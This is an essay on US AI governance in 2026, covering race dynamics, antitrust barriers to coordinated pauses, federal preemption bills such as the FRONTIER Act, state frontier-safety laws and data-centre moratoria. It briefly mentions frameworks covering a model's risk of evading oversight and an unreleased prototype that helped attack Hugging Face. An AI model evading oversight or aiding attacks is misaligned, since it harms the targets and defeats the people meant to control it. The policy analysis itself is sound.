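A regulator can watch three laboratories more closely than thirty, and three may be less inclined to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team can move faster by giving up some safety. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster rises with the amount of safety the winner gave up. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. OpenAI made a related promise in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to assist it.

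Having few AI companies does not necessarily prevent a race, since two rivals can race as fiercely as ten, and the leading American laboratories are already few. Antitrust advocates also argue that concentration is itself harmful, because customers, workers and governments come to depend on companies they cannot replace. In September 2026 the European Union's top antitrust enforcer said that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

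Breaking up an AI company by splitting its laboratory into two competing ones would conflict directly with the wish for fewer companies in the race. Separating laboratories from the cloud companies that fund them would not change the number of laboratories, and much of the antitrust camp's concern is with such partnerships. The AI Now Institute criticises Britain's competition regulator for deciding in May 2024 that it had no grounds to investigate Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral, because it did not believe the two had "ceased to be distinct". AI Now argues that regulators designed merger rules for takeovers and miss looser forms of control.

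Separating a laboratory from its rich partner could satisfy antitrust advocates without making supervision harder, but the laboratory might then have to race harder for revenue.

### Can rivals lawfully agree to slow down?

Antitrust law creates a sharper conflict when competing companies try to cooperate on safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, without weighing benefits and harms, and agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a coordinated pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output, since rivals would be promising each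 other not to develop or release products.

Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

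| Version | What binds the companies | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing, since each company decides for itself | Low |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate |
| Formal agreement | Promises to each other | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Statutory duty | A law that requires developers to stop | Largely disappears |

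The features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an unlawful agreement. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might treat catastrophic AI risk more leniently, but few company lawyers would want to risk triple damages to test that.

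Within a week of Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint, filed on 18 September, relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and Altman's reply as proof that they went ahead anyway.

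Endorsing an essay on social media is weak evidence of a binding agreement. The plaintiffs have better evidence in a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, though that work may not have involved slowing anything down. The plaintiffs do not oppose regulation. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they accept that companies may ask for rules or an exemption, and their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled safety.

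An antitrust exemption has supporters in Congress, where senators secured a narrow one in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Opposition grew once the companies asked publicly. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation, though he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. By October the companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration described as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

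Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several lawful routes to joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts, most of whom rejected a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance. One option they raised was the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. The government has little current guidance to offer because it has withdrawn its guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. It asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to the Mercatus Center.

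Congress could also copy the antitrust exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks, an idea raised in Lawfare in March 2026. That would protect companies that share test results or warn each other about a dangerous capability, but not a joint promise to stop training, which extinction-focused researchers want most.

A pause that companies agree on privately therefore conflicts directly with current antitrust law, but a pause ordered by the government does not. If Congress required every developer to stop at a specified capability, the companies would not be conspiring, and antitrust advocates would lose their main objection. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this kind of advance regulation because the major developers had shown that they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe.

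A statutory limit would also affect how many companies compete. It would stop the leaders first, and developers a few months behind could then catch up. Antitrust advocates would probably welcome the narrower gap, but extinction-focused researchers would have to supervise more companies that could each cross the limit with one more training run.

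## Should safety rules for frontier AI be traded for limits on state laws?

Only a government can order every frontier developer to stop without raising the antitrust problem, and in the United States that most likely means Congress. The leading House proposals would give the federal government new powers over frontier developers but would also preempt some state laws.

A federal law can set a minimum standard without preempting stricter state laws. The federal minimum wage works this way, and about 30 states require employers to pay more. A preemptive law also sets a maximum. If a state sues a company for breaking a stricter rule, the company can argue that federal law overrides that rule, and the state loses if the court agrees.

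Federal preemption of state AI laws divides people who want AI restrained because they depend on different governments. Advocates for children, workers and civil rights have won many of their laws in the states, including California's rules on companion chatbots. Researchers focused on extinction risk need a regulator that can inspect a few very large companies and negotiate with China, and the Constitution bars states from making treaties. One federal bill could therefore give these researchers audits while overriding the state laws that the other advocates have already won.

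### The vote of 99 to 1

Congress first considered preempting state AI laws with no safety rules in return. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. LawAI, a legal research group, says the ban would have replaced every state AI law that was not generally applicable with "essentially nothing". Senator Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money because the Senate's rules for budget bills exclude provisions that do not affect the budget.

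The opponents had little else in common. Forty attorneys general from both parties warned that residents would lose protection from deepfakes and scams, while 17 Republican governors defended their states' right to govern. Common Sense Media and other child-safety groups worried about chatbots, and musicians worried about AI copies of their voices, which Tennessee had outlawed. Unions and civil-rights groups objected too. Among those concerned with catastrophic risk, the Future of Life Institute campaigned against the ban, and Dario Amodei argued in the New York Times that ten years was far too long when AI was changing so quickly. He proposed a federal transparency standard that could then replace state laws, which is the trade Congress is now considering.

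These groups could work together because they needed to agree only that the provision should be removed. More than 140 organisations signed a single letter to Congress without having to accept one another's views on what AI laws should contain.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, nearly broke the alliance by agreeing with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. The exemption would not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics replied that a company could call almost any effective law a burden. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in moving to strike the whole provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Cruz in the majority and only Thom Tillis opposed.

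The vote margin exaggerates the Senate's opposition to preemption, since some senators probably voted with the majority only because the outcome was already settled. It is also weak evidence of how senators would vote on preemption that came with safety rules.

Supporters of preemption soon tried to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill, which lawmakers opposed in a November 2025 letter to congressional leaders (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Congress left the moratorium out, and Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress. In March 2026 the White House asked for a national standard that would preempt state laws imposing "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. That wording is close to the language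 that had caused Blackburn's compromise to fail.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. LawAI calls the draft a true compromise, meaning that "everyone hates it". Obernolte had supported the 2025 ban, and Trahan wanted more oversight of AI.

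The main duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. They would have to publish a safety framework explaining how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have to cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

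Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, or about $55 million a day, the maximum fine would be under 2% of revenue.

In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people use AI and how companies deploy it, so most of the laws that advocates for children and civil rights rely on would remain enforceable. New York's ban on offering companion chatbots to minors, for example, regulates deployment.

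Two California laws would have lost force. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that this requirement burdens start-ups and open-source developers, and that reporting should concentrate on the frontier. SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The draft would have blocked part of SB 942 and asked a federal standards agency to write voluntary standards instead. The trade would therefore have set back deployment-harm advocates, whose demands include disclosure of training data and labels on synthetic media.

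It is less clear what would have happened to state laws on frontier safety. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" them, a word that Roll Call noted has no separate legal meaning in the text. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Illinois's law would survive. When lawyers, reporters and sponsors read a clause differently, companies can dispute its meaning in court, and a state may hesitate to enforce its law until a judge decides.

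The line between development and use is also unclear. Suppose a state forbids employers to use hiring software that discriminates by race. That law governs use, so the draft would leave it alone. If the state also requires the software's developer to test it for racial bias before selling it, the developer could argue that this requirement regulates development. Many harms are easiest to prevent during development, so the draft might have suspended the state's power to prevent discrimination, even though the state could still punish it.

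### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is the model for the state frontier laws. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

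Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that made New York's RAISE Act similar to SB 53 before signing it in December 2025. Under the act, which takes effect in January 2027, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. Illinois lawmakers passed the third law, SB 315, in May 2026.

The three laws are similar enough to weaken the argument for preemption. Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor of the federal bill, warned of a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But so far only three states have such laws, and a company can largely satisfy them by writing one framework and meeting the shortest deadline. The argument for preemption will be stronger if states start requiring different audits, because a developer might then have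 to run the same dangerous-capability tests several times using incompatible methods.

The state laws are also limited, because none of the duties described above lets officials stop a company from training a model or using it internally. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), published in September, the laws' sponsors called for a pacing framework that third parties would have to be able to verify. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They described the framework as an addition to state, federal and international action, needed because AI was probably advancing faster than governments could act.

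Their statement is an unusually frank admission from people who had just passed the country's strongest frontier AI laws. It also complicates the case for refusing any trade of those laws, because extinction-focused researchers would lose reports and published plans but might gain a regulator that could order a halt.

### The FRONTIER Act narrows the trade

Obernolte and Trahan responded to the criticism by introducing a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July.

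| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State rules blocked | Laws specifically regulating AI development | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| Duration of the block | Three years | No expiry date |
| Outside checks | Audits twice a year | Annual audits, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No channel for reporting violations |

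The revised bill sorts developers by size. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Companies in that tier would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private assessor that could see their unredacted records at any time. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

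The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary found a danger again each time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could bring up to ten years in prison. This power would cover the unreleased prototype that helped attack Hugging Face, if it met the bill's definition of a frontier model.

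The power is still much weaker than a pause. It applies only to a present or impending catastrophe, so the Secretary could not use it to impose Amodei's waiting period as a routine precaution. Assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a company that expects its model to cure diseases could use that test to justify serious danger. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

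The preemption clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much better for the other camps than the June version. States could still protect minors, including through age checks and parental controls, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, so someone injured by a chatbot could sue its maker under ordinary product liability law. A state rule requiring tests for racial bias would probably survive too, because bias is not one of the three blocked subjects.

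One remaining gap is that the clause on incident reports mentions the "material failure of a safety mitigation" without tying it to catastrophe. If a state required developers to report cases in which a chatbot's suicide safeguards had failed an adult, a company could argue that the clause blocked the rule, and the exemption for minors would not apply. A court might well decide that Congress meant only catastrophic failures, but adding a phrase to say so would avoid the dispute.

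A second gap matters to extinction-focused researchers. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that most Claude models released in 2026 did not reach, and federal officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. If California responded by extending its own disclosure rules to models above 10^25, a developer between the two thresholds might escape both state and federal rules, because the bill blocks new state duties on anyone who builds or trains an AI model. California could argue that the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models and therefore leaves smaller ones to the states. Either reading is plausible, so it would be safer to preempt state rules only for companies that have equivalent federal duties.

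### Where the groups stand

The groups that have taken positions do not divide neatly between extinction and present harms.

| Group | Main concern | Proposal | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Children's use of media and AI | 2025 ban | Opposed |
| Tech Oversight Project | Large technology companies' power | June 2026 draft | Opposed, because it "trades away" child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws |
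| Unions and advocates in the Economic Policy Institute's letter | Workers | Any federal AI law | A federal minimum that states can exceed |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Dangers from advanced AI | June 2026 draft | Welcomed the focus on catastrophe and loss of control, but opposed preemption |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Advanced AI and consumer harms | Both 2026 proposals | Called preemption a "generational mistake"; found the revised bill better but still objects to preemption |
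| LawAI | Law for advanced AI | June 2026 draft | Reject it as written, but pass a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers |
| AVERI | Independent audits of frontier AI | FRONTIER Act | Praised the audits and the narrower preemption |

Of the groups in the table, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation most clearly wanted stronger protection from dangerous AI in June, but both opposed limiting state laws to get it. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned a floor into a "federal ceiling", and Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project used the same metaphor. Carson's group also ran advertisements in Trahan's home state before the draft came out.

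AVERI, which promotes outside audits, is more favourable to the bill in its statement in Capitol Releases. It has an obvious reason to value a bill that requires audits, but LawAI reached a similar view before the revised bill existed, so self-interest is not the only explanation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. States could probably keep their own whistleblower protections, since whistleblowing is not among the blocked subjects.

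The bill has moved slowly. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, called for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack. On 16 September Trahan and her fellow Democrat Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act on AI immediately. The next day Saxena reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will die.

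### A bill without the trade

Most of this clash arises because legislators have put safety rules and limits on state laws in the same bills. They could require audits of Anthropic without overriding New York's chatbot law, and the audits would be just as strong. None of the three camps wants preemption for its own sake. The demand comes mainly from companies that want one set of rules, and from legislators who agree with those companies or need the votes of their allies.

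The demands conflict directly on one narrow point, because a single national standard for frontier audits would prevent states from requiring stricter audits of the same models. But this divides supporters of uniformity from supporters of state power, and people worried about extinction could reasonably join either side. One strong federal regulator might serve them better than several weak state ones, while independent states would protect them if a hostile administration neglected the federal law.

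A bill without the trade could keep the best parts of the FRONTIER Act and change the rest:

- The published frameworks, annual audits, licensed assessors and emergency orders would stay.
- A clause would state that federal rules are a minimum and that states may go further.
- One report could satisfy both governments wherever their requirements match. SB 53 already lets California accept federal incident reporting that is at least as strict as its own.
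- Employees could report violations directly to the federal regulator, with protection from retaliation.
- Officials could lower the computing threshold as well as raise it.

The third item addresses much of the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because it removes duplicate paperwork without taking power from any state. It would not satisfy a company that objects to strict state rules themselves.

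Such a bill would have trouble passing. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that in June the White House was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. Republicans who want uniform rules would gain nothing from supporting the bill. The realistic choice may be between a narrow trade and no federal law.

The 2025 ban was a bad bargain for everyone who wants AI restrained. The June draft was also a poor one, because it suspended a broad class of state laws in exchange for audits of a few companies. The FRONTIER Act is close to a trade worth making, and would be one if preemption applied only to companies with matching federal duties and expired after a few years. Congress would then have to show that the federal rules were working before renewing it.

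The camps would still feel different pressure to accept such a trade. State laws protecting children and workers stay in force while Congress debates, so their defenders can wait for a better bill. Extinction-focused researchers who expect dangerous systems within a few years cannot risk waiting, because no state law provides what they most want from Washington, the power to stop a model before its release.

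## Is a moratorium on data centres a shared demand or a different one?

A moratorium on data centres temporarily halts their approval, construction or expansion. States and towns can often stop a company from building a data centre, although no state can yet order it to stop training a model. In 2026, blocking data centres became one of the most popular ways to restrain AI in the United States. Companies can still train and sell models on the chips they already have during a moratorium, so it is neither a development pause nor a deployment pause.

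Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the main federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, on 25 March. The halt would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The House version, which Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June, would also stop companies from expanding existing data centres (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

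### Why people want one

Many supporters start from what the buildings do to their neighbours. Data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and the Department of Energy thinks the share could reach 6.7–12% by 2028, according to Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. Residents fear that utilities will charge them for the new power lines, and they object to the noise and the use of water and land. The environmental group Food & Water Watch adds pollution from fossil fuels and damage to the climate in its petition for the bill, *Congress: Sponsor the AI Data Center Moratorium Act!*

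Others object to the industry's power, a complaint that cheaper electricity would not answer. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that a tax break for data centres will cost Texas a projected $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that people in rural counties could see that the officials closing their schools for lack of money were "also giving billions to data centers".

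Some supporters of a moratorium want to slow AI itself. The bill would slow development "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. In support, the office cited Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who had all spoken in favour of slowing down, though Hassabis and Amodei favoured it only if other countries did the same.

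People with any of these motives can hold the same placard. They part ways over what should end the halt.

| Proposal | What it would halt | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Gina Hinojosa, governor-elect of Texas | New data centres in Texas | State laws on water, electricity, air and property rights |
| Senator Raphael Warnock, Georgia Democrat | Construction in Georgia | Exceptions for projects that don't raise bills, pollute or depend on secret deals |
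| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Construction nationwide | A federal law covering AI safety, jobs, electricity costs and the environment |

Only the federal bill has a condition about AI itself. A developer that supplied its own clean power, limited noise and published its contracts could meet Warnock's conditions and still train an extremely dangerous model there.

### The November 2026 vote

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*; Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven.

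The measures varied widely in strength. Five Ohio towns, including Granville and Urbana, approved outright bans, and four others banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Several Illinois votes were only advisory. A Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million, whatever its purpose. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects, including data centres.

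A town usually votes on data centres because somebody wants to build one there, so the 41 places are not a fair sample of the country. However, polls also find majority opposition. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) puts opposition to one near home at 71%, up from 42% a year earlier.

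A moratorium was also an issue in several races. Hinojosa, a Democrat, campaigned on one in Texas and unseated Governor Greg Abbott. Abbott had told the state's environmental regulator in September to halt data centre permits, so neither candidate was defending unrestricted building by election day. In New Hampshire, the Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, called for a moratorium and won re-election, according to Krueger, who proposed the "hardwired" pause. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", although Husted had sponsored a bill meant to make technology companies pay for their own power. Residents of Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it.

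A Newsweek analysis found that the lawmakers most in favour of faster building were the most likely to lose (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). This is weaker evidence than it sounds because Democrats won both chambers of Congress that night, and the count would include Republicans who lost over the economy or the president.

### What did the voters mean?

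Krueger argues that voters want a pause on AI development itself and that the midterms weren't really about data centres. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who co-sponsored the ban on superintelligence, called the revolt against data centres "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Other accounts describe more immediate grievances. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) emphasises electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI's expansion. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) describes a rebellion against "tech oligarchs".

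The exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but it combined the two, so it cannot show how many voters were influenced by AI and how many by data centres.

Polls about AI itself give Krueger better support. He cites September surveys by the Wall Street Journal and Politico as evidence that Americans across the political spectrum favour a pause in AI development. He also reports that most Americans, including 70% of Democrats, would support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. Stanciuc mentions earlier polls in which voters in Iowa and Ohio put AI safety ahead of winning the AI race.

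Krueger is probably right that many voters would welcome a pause, but they may have voted against a data centre for unrelated reasons. A better test would be to ask opponents of a local data centre whether they would still object if it did not affect their bills or water, and many might not. The economist Matt Hasan, quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), distinguishes "a coalition demanding accountability" from one prepared to halt construction nationally.

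### How Food & Water Watch came to oppose advanced AI

One environmental group has already shifted its focus from data centres to AI itself. In a March statement, Food & Water Watch first supported the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill mainly because of household costs (*Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket*, 2026). Twelve days later, its policy director, Mitch Jones, responded to an OpenAI policy paper by calling for the growth of the whole AI industry to be reined in (Food & Water Watch, *OpenAI Releases Policy Guide to "Keep People First"*, 2026).

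In September Food & Water Watch asked its supporters to back the Sanders–Casar bill. Its petition, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, begins with the warning that AI has a greater than 10% chance of wiping out humanity, and calls for brakes on advanced AI until sufficient safety mechanisms exist. On 13 November Jones and a colleague went further under the group's own name, writing that advances by companies like Anthropic threaten the economy, democracy and the planet (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026, *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*).

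Many deployment-harm advocates see executives' warnings of catastrophe as self-promotion, but Food & Water Watch treats them as a confession. Its petition quotes Sam Altman and Amodei on the danger, then points out that the same people have been building "dirty AI data centers" and fighting regulation.

The group kept campaigning for its older cause. On 5 November it published a letter in which more than 160 organisations opposed data centres on public lands (Gladstone, 2026, *160+ Groups to Congress*), and on 17 November it hosted a press conference where House Democrats called for a national moratorium. The group is only one organisation, but its work is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction must draw attention away from present harms.

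### AI Now and the permitting law

The AI Now Institute opposes the building boom for a different reason, one that doesn't depend on the risk of extinction. In 2025 it described AI as "a fight about power, not progress". The clearest recent test of its position was the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a law of nearly 500 pages that speeds up federal approval of power lines, pipelines, solar farms and other large projects. The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. President Trump signed it two days later, after a fight that deeply divided Democrats (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*).

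Few of BAAJA's provisions mention data centres, but Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, considers it very much a data centre bill because electricity is the biggest obstacle to opening new ones. The law also gives a project's opponents 150 days to challenge a federal environmental review in court, down from six years, and only those who commented on the project beforehand may sue. A court that finds a flaw can send the review back to the agency but can no longer cancel the approval (Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days*, 2026).

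In return, federal regulators must make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democratic sponsor, estimated that data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under the old rules.

The *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (AI Now Institute, 2026) calls the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the industry. The institute objects that the bill takes away the few levers that local, state and Tribal authorities hold and speeds up building in exchange for "token ratepayer protections". Two academics similarly told congressional staff that they expected little or no benefit for household budgets (Cha and Kircher, 2026, *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*).

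AI Now has the stronger case on the speed of building. An extra $35 billion over ten years is $3.5 billion a year, about 0.5% of the $700 billion that four companies expected to invest in 2026, so it will not slow them down. The gain for households is modest, about $27 a year each if all of the money reached the country's 130 million or so households.

AI Now's complaint about local powers is partly right. The new limits on lawsuits weaken residents and Tribes fighting a project that needs federal approval, but they do not by themselves undo towns' own bans, such as those Ohio voters approved in November. Heatmap reports that opponents planned from the first hours to tie the bill to data centres, and concludes that the bill is neither a pure gift to the industry nor a penalty.

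The law also split people who object to data centres on environmental grounds. Wind and solar farms need new power lines to reach cities, so the clean-energy industry supported the bill, while the Sierra Club and most other environmental groups opposed it because it also helps pipelines.

### Would a moratorium give each camp what it wants?

A moratorium would give people who live beside a proposed site nearly everything they ask for, at least while it lasted. They would care little if the company built somewhere else.

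Relocation would matter a great deal to extinction-focused researchers, because a model trained in another state or country is just as dangerous. Town bans push projects to the next town, and Food & Water Watch suspects that companies are considering public lands to avoid local opposition. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centres hold only about 45% of planned American capacity, Stanciuc reports. The federal bill would restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections, to stop companies from moving abroad, according to Converge Digest. That would help with American chips, but it could not stop China from installing its own.

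A national halt could still deprive the leading laboratories of a lot of computing power. Nexus Hubbard, a Texas site now under construction, has a planned capacity of 6,400 megawatts and would mostly serve Anthropic. All American data centres drew an average of about 20,000 megawatts in 2023, so this site could use almost a third as much. One of the companies' first lawsuits would be over whether a halt on "new" projects covers sites where work has already begun.

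Even then, companies could go on training with the chips they already have, and better methods would let them get more and more out of those chips. Krueger therefore says a moratorium on data centres "isn't enough" and prefers his plan for inference-only chips.

Deployment-harm advocates would gain some check on the industry's growth, but not on most uses of AI. The face-recognition program that led police to Angela Lipps does not need a new data centre. A halt would also make existing data centres scarcer and more valuable, which would favour the companies that already own the most, a problem for anyone whose main complaint is corporate power. Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, also warned of scarcity, saying that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

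In *AI Regulation*, the AI Now Institute argues against relying on construction limits alone. It says rules for data centres and rules for AI belong together, so that any centre that does get built cannot serve technology that harms people.

Attention-economy critics would gain the least from a moratorium. It would not restrict chatbots designed to flatter users or discourage them from leaving, and existing servers can run the companion apps that worry Jonathan Haidt. Scarce computing power might lead companies to ration free chatbots, but they could just as easily reserve it for the customers who are most attached and most willing to pay.

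### The argument from leverage

Supporters can accept most of this and still want the moratorium because it would change the bargaining in Congress. Companies can now keep building if Congress does nothing, but under the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill they would have to stop. Companies that now spend money to block AI laws would therefore need one to pass. The conditions for lifting the halt include preventing the release of harmful products, so critics of the attention economy could win a design law through the moratorium, even though halting construction doesn't itself regulate design.

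The demand for a moratorium also brings in people whom no other AI campaign has reached. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) argues that it unites Republican and Democratic, rural and urban communities. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for a moratorium after the midterms, and Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, supports local ones.

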